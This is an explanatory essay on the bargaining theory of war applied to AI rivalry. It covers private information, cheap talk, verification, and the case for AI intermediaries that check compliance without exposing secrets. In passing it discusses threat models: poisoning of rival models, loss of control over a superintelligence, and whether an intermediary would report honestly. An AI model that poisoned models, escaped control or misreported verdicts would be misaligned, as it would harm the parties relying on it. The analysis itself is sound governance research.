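# Can AI verification fix bargaining failures caused by private information?

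## Why can rivals fail to agree on a deal that both would prefer?

The bargaining theory of war, developed in political science and game theory, treats fighting as a failed negotiation. Two states that want the same territory can divide it by treaty or go to war over it, and a war will kill people and destroy property whoever wins. Whatever division the war ends in, both states would have done better to agree on it beforehand and avoid those losses. Scholars try to explain why states so often fail to do this. The same question applies to the governments and companies now building advanced AI, if an unrestrained race would leave all of them worse off than some agreed limit.

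The usual starting point is James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), which observes that people explain wars in three broad ways. Leaders may be irrational, they may enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, or they may weigh the likely losses carefully and still fight. Fearon thought the first two mattered a good deal in practice, but he set them aside to ask how careful leaders could end up at war. He found most existing answers incomplete because they showed only why war might appeal to one side or the other. A full answer has to show what stopped the two sides from finding an outcome they both preferred to war.

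### The bargaining range

Suppose the thing in dispute is worth 1 in total, and the sides can split it in any proportion. If they fight, side A wins with probability p and takes everything; otherwise side B does. War costs A an amount a and costs B an amount b, in the same units as the prize. Both sides know all of these numbers. To A, then, war is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − a = p − a

and to B it is worth 1 − p − b. Now consider a peaceful split that gives A a share x and B the rest. A prefers the split to war if x is more than p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b, which rearranges to x being less than p + b. So every split that gives A between p − a and p + b beats fighting for both sides, and because a and b are positive there is always some such split. This interval is the bargaining range.

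If A would win a war with probability p = 0.6 and fighting would cost each side 0.1, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Those add up to 0.8 because fighting destroys the other 0.2. Both sides therefore prefer any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7, and a 60–40 split leaves each of them 0.1 better off than war would. If A's army improves until p = 0.8, the change in relative strength moves the range to between 0.7 and 0.9, but the range is still 0.2 wide because its width depends only on the costs of conflict.

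Fearon measured costs relative to how much a side values the prize, so a state that barely cares about the territory has a high cost, *a*, even if it expects light casualties. A state with a low *a* will bear a lot to get its way, which political scientists call resolve.

The result needs only modest assumptions. Both sides must accept that there is one true probability of victory, even if they can only estimate it. They must not enjoy gambling with the survival of the state (Fearon allowed that Hitler may have been an exception). The prize must also be divisible enough that some feasible split falls within the bargaining range. If leaders dislike risk, the range is wider and exists even when war costs nothing, because they prefer a sure share to an all-or-nothing gamble.

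### Why the sides miss it

Fearon found two convincing explanations and a weaker one. The first combines private information, a fact that bears on the bargain and that only one side knows, with an incentive to misrepresent it. If each side in the example above is privately certain of winning, each holds out for 0.9, and no split can satisfy both. Ignorance alone does not explain this, because the two could share what they know and reach a common estimate. But each expects better terms if its rival thinks it stronger or more determined than it is, so each discounts what the other says. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but it changed little in Berlin, where Germany's secretary of state had written three days earlier that some bluster from St. Petersburg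 was certain.

Fearon himself had doubts about how often hidden facts about military strength cause wars. He knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own chances of winning because a rival refused to back down, although leaders revise their view of a rival's resolve all the time. He thought disagreements about strength might come more from the difficulty of forecasting a war than from secrets. If he was right, revealing the secrets would settle fewer of these disagreements than the model implies.

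A commitment problem occurs when a deal fails because one side would later gain by breaking it and both know this. It can occur even when neither side has private information. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who prefer living in peace to an open gunfight. Each knows the other's preferences, but without a sheriff to enforce a peace, neither can trust the other to keep it. The prospect of future dealings doesn't help, because a gunslinger who is betrayed will be dead and unable to retaliate.

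The same thing can happen with the numbers used above if the costs stay at 0.1 each but A wins 75 percent of the time when it strikes first and only 50 percent when B does. A now needs at least 0.65 to refrain from attacking and B needs at least 0.4, which adds up to 1.05, more than there is to divide. Many splits would still be better for both than war, but under any of them at least one side would gain by attacking first. A growing imbalance of power has a similar effect over time, because the rising side cannot promise today that it won't press its advantage later. The political scientist Robert Powell went on to model such shifts in detail.

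Fearon gave less weight to stakes that can't be divided, such as the Spanish throne, which was the subject of the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War. Rivals can usually get around the problem by paying each other, making concessions on another issue, or drawing lots, as Mafia families apparently have done to share out construction contracts. When states do none of these things, Fearon suspected that the cause was usually domestic politics rather than the object itself.

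### From war to AI rivalry

In AI, the bargainers may be states, chiefly the United States and China, or the companies that develop the most capable models. These two levels are hard to separate. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the US government buys AI from private firms and may draw closer to them, and that foreign governments may assume a close link even where none exists. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A deal between two American firms therefore also bears on the balance of power between the United States and China.

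Rivals might bargain over a pause in development, a ceiling on what new models can do, or a duty to give advance warning of large training runs, the long computations that produce new models. Actual talks have so far been less ambitious. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had described plans to discuss testing advanced models before release and preserving human control. It did not indicate whether the incident channel was working yet. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said after the summit that both presidents wanted humans to take part in any military decision an AI system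 makes, but his account included no method for either government to check the other.

In the model, x now represents the terms of the limit instead of a share of territory. Those terms are how long a pause lasts, how high the ceiling is, and what the side that gives up more receives in return. Side payments are possible in principle. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two governments also disagree over advanced AI chips and export controls. Negotiators could trade access to chips for a limit on capability. Bessent did not hint at such a trade, and told CNBC that Washington would restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

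Rivalry over AI can lead to several costly outcomes that, like war, both sides would like to avoid. The mildest is a race in which everybody cuts corners. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a technical paper on AI systems with several owners, describes two nations that cannot agree on how a jointly owned system should behave, so each builds its own and has less time to make it safe. Sabotage is more severe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an escalation from cyberattacks and the poisoning of a rival's models to the destruction of data centres. The most severe outcome is a preventive strike, an attack meant to stop a rival before it gets too far ahead. Patell and Guest note that analysts disagree widely about how likely that is. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that because AI projects are vulnerable to attack, the threat of sabotage alone could deter states from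 starting the most destabilising ones, much as nuclear weapons deterred attack in the Cold War.

The costs a and b could be very large. Katzke and Futerman (2024) list three dangers of a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, in *The Manhattan Trap*. The race could provoke a war between great powers, the winner could lose control of what it built, and even a controlled system could give a few people enough power to end democracy in the winning country. If they are right, the bargaining range for AI is much wider than in an ordinary territorial dispute, and the failure to find a deal within it is harder to explain. This holds only to the extent that the governments concerned believe in the dangers.

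AI rivals also have plenty of private information. An outsider can estimate the size of a data centre from satellite images, but the essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* notes that it is much harder to tell which algorithms are running inside or how capable the resulting models are, particularly once developers keep their best models to themselves. Well-placed spies would uncover some of this.

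### A race with only one winner

One might object that a theory about dividing a prize is of little use in an AI race, where the first to arrive takes everything. Patell and Guest discuss the fear of a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get one's way across every kind of power and to keep that position indefinitely. On this view, rivals can't reach a deal by dividing the advantage, because it can't be shared.

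The objection is weaker than it looks, because war in Fearon's model is already winner-take-all. The victor gets the whole prize, and the sides divide it only if they settle. A race that A wins with probability p, at costs a and b to the two sides, has the same form. A settlement can also divide what the capability yields rather than the capability itself. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* makes roughly this point when it says that a rival's superintelligence would be quite acceptable, compared with the risk of nuclear war, if the rival could guarantee to share the wealth and leave other countries alone. Risk-averse governments also dislike all-or-nothing gambles, so a more decisive prize ought to widen the range of deals both sides would accept.

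Neither side could be confident that the settlement would last, because a winner with a decisive advantage could break it and nobody could punish it. Fearon analysed a similar problem. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use them as leverage for further demands. The main difficulty was that ceding the islands would have changed the balance of power in the next negotiation, not that the islands were indivisible.

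He added that this mechanism leads to war only under restrictive conditions. Even the smallest feasible concession must cause a jump in the military odds, because otherwise the sides could keep adjusting the division in small steps. Katzke and Futerman argue for a similar condition in AI, where superintelligence would confer a decisive military advantage only if capability leaps ahead, since gradual improvement would let rivals keep pace or intervene. Nobody knows whether AI will progress gradually or in a leap. If progress comes in steps small enough for rivals to notice and answer, the divided pie is a fair model of AI rivalry. If it comes in a leap, the bargaining range still exists and private information can still hide it, but a deal would also need some way to make the winner keep its promises.

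The same essay gives a better than even chance that a country with sole possession of superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, but Patell and Guest cite work that finds this unlikely on technical grounds. They also think the uncertainty helps prevent war, because a government needs less reassurance to hold back if it doubts that such an advantage is possible, that its rival will get it, or that its rival would abuse it.

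### Verification and the AI intermediary

Verification is any process that gives one side evidence for a claim beyond the other side's word. Satellite photographs can provide such evidence, and so can an inspector with access to the building. Katzke and Futerman use "verification regime" more narrowly, for a set of mechanisms that check whether a state is complying with an agreement not to pursue superintelligence.

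Letting someone inspect a secret gives it away. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in the sale of information, and *Conditional Recall* (2025) retells his argument. A buyer wants to examine the information before paying for it, but once he has examined it, he already has it. A government would face the same problem if it opened its best model to a rival's engineers to prove that the model fell under some ceiling.

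One proposed solution is an AI intermediary, a system that gets access to one party's secrets and reports only agreed conclusions to the other party. Its report, called the verdict, might be as short as "below the agreed limit". This differs from the AI-assisted mediation that *TASRA* (2023) describes, in which an assistant carries useful information between two negotiators and proposes contracts to them. That assistant passes on what the parties choose to tell it, and in Fearon's model, statements that a party loses nothing by making do not change the risk of war. The intermediary therefore has to examine the secrets itself. A more intelligent AI would still need that access because, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes, these bargaining failures come from the parties' incentives and not from a lack of ability, so general advances in AI may not fix them.

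It is an open engineering question whether anyone can build an intermediary that reads the right files, reports honestly, leaks nothing and convinces both sides that it does all three. If someone can, Fearon's account suggests the hypothesis that rivals who fail to agree because they cannot check each other's claims should reach agreements once the intermediary checks those claims for them.

Katzke and Futerman use an example to explain why a state would race, but it also shows the idea at its most promising. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally disastrous. If it cares above all about survival, it will build. But the 20 percent is a belief about what China will do, and credible evidence of Chinese restraint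 would reverse the decision if it brought that figure below 10 percent.

The hypothesis depends mostly on its claim that private information causes the bargaining failure. Patell and Guest make a similar distinction between causes. If a state can prevent a war simply by conveying what it wants and what it can do, the problem was one of information. If it would still have reason to break its promise later, someone must change its incentives or its options. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* treats broken promises as the greater danger. It also warns that openness could backfire, since a government that learns how advanced its rival is may become more frightened and readier to strike.

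## How does private information cause conflict, and what would a proven fact change?

Suppose a government proposes terms for limiting AI development to a rival whose strength it can't see. The stakes are worth 1 in total. If the rival refuses, the two sides race or fight, which reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A strong rival would win 70 percent of the time and a weak one 30 percent. The rival knows whether it is strong or weak, but the government knows only that the two are equally likely. The government makes a single offer, which the rival can accept or reject.

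A strong rival expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from conflict, so it accepts a share of 0.6 or more. A weak rival expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so it accepts a share of 0.2 or more.

### The proposer's gamble

The proposer has two sensible offers. If it offers 0.6, either kind of rival accepts and the proposer keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, a weak rival accepts and the proposer keeps 0.8, but a strong rival refuses. The proposer then has a 30 percent chance of winning the conflict, so fighting is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the proposer. An offer between 0.2 and 0.6 would give a weak rival more than it needs to accept, and a strong rival would still refuse.

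If the rival is equally likely to be weak or strong, the low offer earns the proposer 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 on average, against 0.4 for the safe one. The low offer is therefore the proposer's best choice given what it knows, even though it leads to conflict in half the cases. Giving a strong rival any share between 0.6 and 0.8 would have left both sides better off than fighting, but the proposer won't offer that much while there is a good chance that the rival is weak.

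Political scientists call this the risk-return tradeoff. In Fearon's version, the rival can be any of a whole range of types, so each increase in the demand slightly raises both the risk of war and the gain if the rival gives in. Unless the proposer's own costs of fighting are fairly high, its best demand carries some risk of war.

If q is the chance that the rival is strong, the low offer earns 0.8 − 0.6q, which is more than the safe offer's 0.4 whenever q is below two thirds. Above two thirds the proposer makes the safe offer, and there is no conflict for a verifier to prevent. The cutoff equals the gap between the strong and weak rivals' chances of winning, divided by that gap plus the combined harm that conflict does to the two sides, or 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2) here. If conflict did 0.2 of harm to each side instead of 0.1, the cutoff would fall to one half. A government that thought an AI race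 would be disastrous would therefore make the low offer only if it was fairly sure its rival was weak. Hidden strength is more likely to cause conflict when the proposer thinks that racing would do little harm compared with what it might win.

### Why the rival can't just say that it is strong

A strong rival could tell the proposer that it is strong. But if the proposer believed this and offered 0.6, a weak rival would make the same claim to get 0.6 instead of 0.2. Since both kinds of rival would claim to be strong, the proposer learns nothing from the claim. It still thinks the two kinds are equally likely, so it offers 0.2.

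Economists call such costless statements cheap talk. Fearon proved that they leave the risk of war unchanged, assuming the side making the demand doesn't choose it at random. His proof covers a rival whose costs of fighting are hidden, but the argument about copying also applies to hidden strength in the example. Costly claims can convey some information, although the cost may itself be a greater risk of war.

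Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win and made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff estimated that Japan had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and they knew how much a decade of reform had improved their own largely untested army. Fearon argues that they might well have shared this information if it would have persuaded the Russians to compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe them, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

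### What proof changes

Now suppose a verifier can establish whether the rival is strong or weak, and both sides trust its verdict. The proposer offers 0.6 to a strong rival and 0.2 to a weak one, and both accept. A weak rival can still claim to be strong, but the verdict will contradict it. Conflict disappears, and the proposer's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6.

The rival gains nothing from the inspection. A strong rival gets 0.6 whether it fights without an inspection or reaches an agreement after one, and a weak rival gets 0.2 either way. Without the inspection, conflict destroys 0.2 in half the cases, an average loss of 0.1. The inspection prevents that loss, but the proposer keeps the whole saving because it sets the terms. The rival therefore has no reason to pay for the inspection or to accept even a small risk that its secrets will leak.

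The outcome changes if the two sides split the surplus, the 0.2 they save by not fighting. With an even split, a proven strong rival gets 0.7 and a proven weak one gets 0.3.

| | No proof | Proof, proposer sets the terms | Proof, surplus split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of conflict | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Proposer's expected payoff | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Strong rival's payoff | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
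| Weak rival's payoff | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

An even split of the surplus leaves the proposer exactly as well off as it was without the verifier, because it gives up the advantage of setting the terms. For both sides to gain, the rival has to receive some of the surplus but less than half. If it gets a quarter, for instance, each side gains 0.05 on average. The verifier removes the waste but doesn't settle how the sides share the gain. They also need a binding agreement on the shares before the inspection. Otherwise, once the proposer knows that its rival is weak, it can break any promise to be generous and offer 0.2, which the rival will still accept.

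### Could a better negotiating procedure do the same job?

The conflict might come from the single offer, in which case longer talks or a neutral arbitrator would prevent it without any proof. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, looked for results that hold for every procedure in which either side can reject a settlement and fight. They used a theorem from economics called the revelation principle. Under this theorem, a simpler scheme in which each side reports its type and has no reason to lie can achieve whatever a given procedure achieves. If no such scheme always produces peace, no procedure does.

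In models of crisis bargaining, whether peace can be guaranteed depends on what the sides are hiding. If everyone knows the odds of victory and only the costs of fighting are private, an arbitrator can always guarantee peace by proposing a split that matches the odds, which both sides will prefer to fighting whatever their costs are. But when peace is guaranteed, a country must expect the same settlement however resolved it is. A more resolved country can do better than a less resolved one only if there is some risk of war.

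Hidden strength is harder to deal with. Fey and Ramsay proved that no procedure can guarantee peace if the two sides' combined costs of war are below a certain threshold. The threshold is the sum of the chances of winning that the strongest type of each side expects before it learns anything about its opponent, minus 1. If the combined costs equal or exceed this threshold, some procedure can guarantee peace.

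In the example, the proposer expects to win half the time and a strong rival expects to win 70 percent of the time, so the threshold is 0.5 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.2. The combined costs are also 0.2, so they just meet it. To keep the peace in every case, a strong rival must get 0.6. A weak rival can act like a strong one, so it must get 0.6 too. That leaves the proposer 0.4, which is what it would expect from fighting a rival of unknown strength. An arbitrator who suggested a 60–40 split could therefore get both sides to agree. If strong rivals were any rarer, or the costs of conflict any lower, even an arbitrator could not get both sides to agree in every case.

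If war costs each side 0.1, then no procedure guarantees peace when the chance of a strong rival is below one half. When that chance is between one half and two thirds, an arbitrator could guarantee peace, but a proposer who sets the terms will risk war. Fey and Ramsay show a similar gap in an earlier model by William Reed, where the rival's strength is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range. In that model, a take-it-or-leave-it offer keeps the peace only if the costs of war are twice what the best procedure would need.

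These theorems are about whether a procedure can guarantee peace, and one that can't might still make war rare. A procedure that could guarantee peace is no use if one side won't adopt it because it expects to do better by gambling. Still, the theorems explain why proof can succeed where better diplomacy fails: without proof, a weak rival can imitate a strong one under any procedure. They also describe another remedy, which is money from a third party. If only a quarter of rivals were strong, an outsider would need to contribute 0.1 to make peace acceptable to everyone, while a verifier could achieve the same result without the subsidy.

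### Hidden strength in the laboratory

In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) tested whether an honest mediator can help when it cannot check what people tell it. Their 144 participants, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College, played in pairs for money. Each pair had 100 points to divide, and each player knew only whether they were strong or weak, not which their opponent was. If a pair failed to agree, the 100 points shrank to 70. A strong player then took all 70 against a weak one, and two players of equal strength got 35 each.

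In one version the players sent each other messages about their strength and then made demands. In another they sent the messages privately to a computer mediator, which proposed a division that either player could refuse. The mediator followed a published program that in theory gives the best possible chance of peace. When strong and weak players were equally common, it worked like this:

- If both players said they were weak, it proposed 50–50.
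- If one said strong and the other weak, it proposed 70–30 five times out of eight and 50–50 otherwise.
- If both said they were strong, it proposed 50–50 half the time and otherwise refused to mediate, which led to conflict.

The refusals discourage lying. If everyone else is honest and accepts the proposals, a weak player expects 43.75 points whether they tell the truth or claim to be strong. Because the proposals are mixed, a strong player who is offered 50–50 can't tell whether the opponent is weak. That player expects 50 points from fighting, the same as from accepting, so they have no reason to refuse. If everybody behaves this way, 87.5 percent of pairs settle.

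With the mediator, 55 percent of pairs settled, compared with 57 percent when the players talked directly. The mediator did make people more honest, since weak players admitted to being weak 57 percent of the time instead of 31 percent. But strong players who had reported truthfully turned down more than a third of the even splits. Casella and colleagues point out that the mediator's plan is fragile, because even a little lying makes a strong player's opponent more likely to be weak, and fighting then becomes the strong player's better bet. When only a third of players were strong, the mediator again did no better than direct talk, with 46 percent of pairs settling compared with 49 percent.

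One experiment with students isn't conclusive. Casella and colleagues mention a related one by Blume and colleagues, in which only one side had private information and mediation brought moderate gains. Still, Casella and colleagues' result is a reason for caution about AI mediators that only pass on what the parties tell them. The players could read the program on a screen, so they had little reason to suspect the mediator of cheating, but they couldn't trust the information it received.

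The experiment didn't include proof of strength, but its payoffs suggest what proof would do. Two strong players would each get 50 points from an even split and only 35 from fighting, so they would do better to settle if each knew the other was strong. Without proof, strong pairs were about 60 percentage points less likely to settle than weak pairs, after adjusting for the version of the game. A weak player who knew the opponent was strong would do better to accept 30 points than to fight and get nothing, and most weak players who had admitted their weakness did accept 30 when the mediator proposed it. A strong player facing a weak one would get 70 from either fighting or that settlement, so might need a little more to prefer peace.

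### Capability, resources and safety

The example treats strength as a single hidden fact, but AI developers have several things to hide. A developer's capability is what its models can do now. Its resources, such as chips, electricity and skilled researchers, affect what it can do later. Both affect its chance of winning a race, and a verifier that reports only one can make matters worse.

Suppose the rival wins 30 percent of the time with a poor model and few chips, 50 percent with either a good model or plenty of chips, and 70 percent with both. It has a 50 percent chance of having each advantage, independently of the other, and conflict reduces each side's payoff by 0.08. Without a verifier, the proposer's best offer is 0.42. Only a rival with both advantages refuses it, so a quarter of cases end in conflict.

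If the verifier reports on the model but not the chips, half the cases end in conflict instead of a quarter. The proposer still offers 0.42 if the model is good but cuts its offer to 0.22 if the model is poor, and a rival with plenty of chips refuses either offer. The proposer would want the report anyway, because its expected payoff rises from 0.49 to 0.50, while the rival's falls from 0.47 to 0.42. These results depend on how much conflict reduces each side's payoff. If the reduction were 0.12, the same partial report would lead the proposer to make safe offers and would eliminate conflict. Proof of both facts eliminates conflict in either case.

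Safety, the likelihood that a developer's systems will behave as intended, works differently from strength because an accident could hurt both sides. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a prize worth 1, and racing lowers each side's expected payoff by 0.1 if the rival's methods are safe or 0.3 if they are dangerous. Each side would then accept 0.4 rather than race if the rival is safe, but only 0.2 if it is dangerous. When the other side sets the terms, a dangerous rival gains by seeming safe, because it could be offered 0.4 instead of 0.2. When the rival sets the terms, a safe rival gains by seeming dangerous, because the other side would settle for 0.2 instead of 0.4. A verifier would therefore have to guard against exaggerated danger as well as exaggerated safety. But an even split gives each side 0.5, which is more than either could expect from racing, whether the rival is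 safe or dangerous. Hidden safety problems can still lead whoever sets the terms to risk a race by demanding too much, but they don't rule out a deal that both sides prefer to racing, as hidden strength sometimes does.

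## Why do rivals refuse inspections that would reassure them?

In the examples so far, the verifier established the agreed facts and exposed nothing else. Human inspectors usually learn more. Someone who enters a missile factory to look for banned missiles will also see the permitted ones, the production line and the guards. This creates a transparency-security tradeoff, because access that proves compliance also exposes secrets or weaknesses that an adversary can use.

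Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to limits on weapons. They find arming puzzling for the same reason as war. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, and rivals could in principle negotiate the result of an arms race without paying for the arms. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. But a state could dispel that fear by opening its factories and bases to show that it isn't building weapons, even though it couldn't show its leaders' resolve in the same way.

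### Enough access to deter cheating, but not too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state (the host) might arm and another (the monitor) wants to prevent it. The host decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to arm in secret. Inspectors make the monitor more likely to detect arming, but what they see may also help the monitor in a war or an arms race. Under a deal, the monitor offers the host better terms for staying unarmed and withdraws them if it catches the host arming.

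A single-round version with invented numbers captures the main idea. Suppose a deal gives each side 0.5 and an arms race leaves each with 0.4. A host that arms in secret and gets away with it ends up with 0.7. If the inspectors catch it, it shuts them out, the race resumes and it gets 0.4. When d is the chance of detection, cheating is worth

0.4d + 0.7(1 − d) = 0.7 − 0.3d

to the host. Complying is worth 0.5, so the inspections deter cheating if d is at least two thirds. They don't have to be perfect, because the host loses a good deal if they catch it.

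The monitor may also be tempted to break the agreement. Suppose a surprise attack is worth 0.4 to the monitor without inspections and 0.65 with access thorough enough to make detection certain, rising in proportion between the two. If inspections detect cheating with probability d, attacking is worth 0.4 + 0.25d, which is more than the 0.5 the monitor gets from the deal whenever d is above 0.4. The host can therefore safely allow inspections with at most a 40 percent chance of catching it cheating, but the monitor needs at least 67 percent, so no level of inspection satisfies both.

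A different split doesn't help. Giving the host a larger share makes it less tempted to cheat, but leaves the monitor with less to lose by attacking. Even if detection were certain, the host would need a share of 0.4 and the monitor 0.65, which adds up to 1.05, more than the whole. With weaker inspections, the total is higher still.

Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing the other side could exploit, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a host that cheats gains no more than it would by arming without a deal, because the monitor sees the arming immediately and can respond just as well as it could have without one. Both sides can therefore sign without weakening their position, and they avoid the cost of an arms race.

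This result connects Fearon's two main explanations for war, because a commitment problem causes the private information that blocks the deal. The monitor can't commit to not exploiting what it learns, so the host keeps the inspectors out, and the monitor then can't tell whether the host is arming.

### Warships, aircraft and satellites

The model implies that states will limit weapons they can already count from outside, but will limit others only if inspectors can verify compliance without seeing too much. The great powers' negotiations between the world wars fit this pattern. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without inspections, because the ships took years to build and spies could easily see them under construction. The British Admiralty thought small violations might escape notice but wouldn't matter much.

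Armies and air forces were harder to limit because factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft and conscripts could quickly enlarge an army. Inspections could have dealt with this, and the Allies had used them in Germany after the First World War. France wanted them in any new agreement. Britain refused, partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that exposing the "bareness of the cupboard" would make France doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

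In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union rejected it, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections themselves. By 1972 satellites could count missile launchers, so the SALT I agreement limited launchers without requiring inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites for the agreement, but they also note that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States. Satellites may therefore be only part of the explanation.

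It is hard to say how often rivals reach such agreements. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them slightly more common than wars between states. Her count includes terms that victors imposed, such as the Treaty of Versailles, and agreements between states on fairly good terms. It can't give a success rate, because nobody has a list of the deals that states could have made but didn't. New START, the last binding agreement that let the United States and Russia check each other's strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 (Rakotoarimanga 2026, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*).

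The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied, including Iraq's weapons programmes, account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows that their cases are important, but not what share of failed deals the tradeoff explains. Their better evidence is that agreements became possible within the same rivalry when the two sides found a less revealing way to check each other.

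### How an intermediary could make inspections safer

One suggested remedy is a third party that gets the necessary access and reveals only whether the host is complying. In principle this removes the tradeoff, but both sides must believe that the third party will report violations honestly and that the monitoring state's spies won't infiltrate it, as American intelligence reportedly infiltrated the UN inspectors in Iraq.

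An AI intermediary would be a third party of this kind. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) observes that there may be no tradeoff if a mechanism can demonstrate compliance without revealing anything else. An intermediary can be useful even if it reveals some other information. If it halves the military value of what the monitor learns at each level of detection in the numerical example, the host can safely allow inspections with an 80 percent chance of catching a violation. The monitor still needs only a 67 percent chance, so the two sides can agree on any level between 67 and 80 percent.

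The closest precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. These missiles were small and mobile, so satellites couldn't track them reliably. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, until officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American stealth technology and radar. Critics within the government also objected that the proposal would have let Soviet inspectors visit even a breakfast cereal factory.

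One Soviet plant was a problem because it made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had identical first stages but second stages of different sizes. American engineers designed an X-ray sensor for the factory exit. It measured the second stage through the missile's closed canister. Coe and Vaynman report that the Soviets later accused the Americans of collecting images several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

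The sensor made the inspections safer, but Soviet leaders had also decided that inspections were less dangerous than they had thought. They concluded that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and disorder. Exposing these would be embarrassing but would hardly affect the balance of power. The INF case therefore supports the idea that narrower inspections can make a deal possible, but it doesn't show that better technology would have been enough.

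The sensor was also much simpler than an AI intermediary. It could measure a missile but couldn't read the factory's records. An intermediary that reads a developer's files could check far more complicated claims, but a spy who gained control of it would also learn far more.

### Can a better monitor make agreement harder?

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, warns that better monitoring technology doesn't always make arms control easier. Vaynman argues that its effect depends partly on whether states can watch each other without cooperation, whether they can demonstrate control over the information they collect, and whether the technology makes violations easier to hide.

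In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies this concern to AI. He imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain amount of computation in advance and allow monitoring of it. To check compliance, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, records of the chips' use and details of the network connecting them. The same data centre could be serving commercial customers, permitted research and intelligence agencies. The monitor could learn from these records how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

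With better analysis, a rival could learn more from the same inspection records. Even a series of brief compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if analysts combined them with satellite images and data on hiring and power consumption. The host also has to consider what future AI systems might infer from data its rival has stored.

Daley thinks this could start a feedback loop. The host fears what its rival might infer from its data, so it provides less. The monitor is then less sure that the host is complying and asks for more access, which makes the host more reluctant. A technically stronger monitor can therefore make agreement harder.

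In the numerical example with the intermediary that halved the value of the exposed secrets, this would happen if better analysis made the same data 1.5 times as effective at detecting cheating but twice as useful for military purposes. The monitor's military gain at any given chance of detection would then be a third larger. The highest chance of detection the host could safely allow would fall from 80 percent to 60 percent, below the 67 percent the monitor needs, so the two sides could no longer reach a deal. If the analysis instead made the data twice as effective at detecting cheating and 1.5 times as useful for military purposes, the range of acceptable inspections would widen.

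Daley doesn't estimate which of these effects would be larger, so his loop is only a possibility. Rivals could draw some of the inferences he worries about without an agreement, since satellites can photograph data centres and anyone can read job advertisements. Harack and colleagues point out that an inspection exposes nothing new if a rival's spies have already learned everything it might reveal. In weighing the risk, the host should count only what the inspection data would add to the rival's knowledge, although that can be hard to predict when harmless facts become revealing in combination.

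An intermediary is therefore most likely to help if it uses its analytical power to reach the same verdict from less information. If its builders instead give the rival more data or more detailed reports so that the rival's analysts can detect more, they may recreate the problem they were trying to solve.

### Three inspections or seven

Engineering alone can't settle how much assurance is enough. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed visits to suspicious sites. According to Daley, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. They also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in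 space, but not underground.

Each government settled on its number, three or seven, by deciding how much risk of undetected cheating it would tolerate, not through a scientific finding. The Soviet side also had to consider the risk of espionage. An American government paper from that year, which Coe and Vaynman cite, judged that Moscow mainly feared inspectors would gather targeting information for an attack on its forces.

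Technical evidence narrowed the disagreement but couldn't end it. A country could muffle an underground test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity, but the method's usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a tester would leave. Daley explains that opponents of a test ban stressed the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed how difficult the deception would be.

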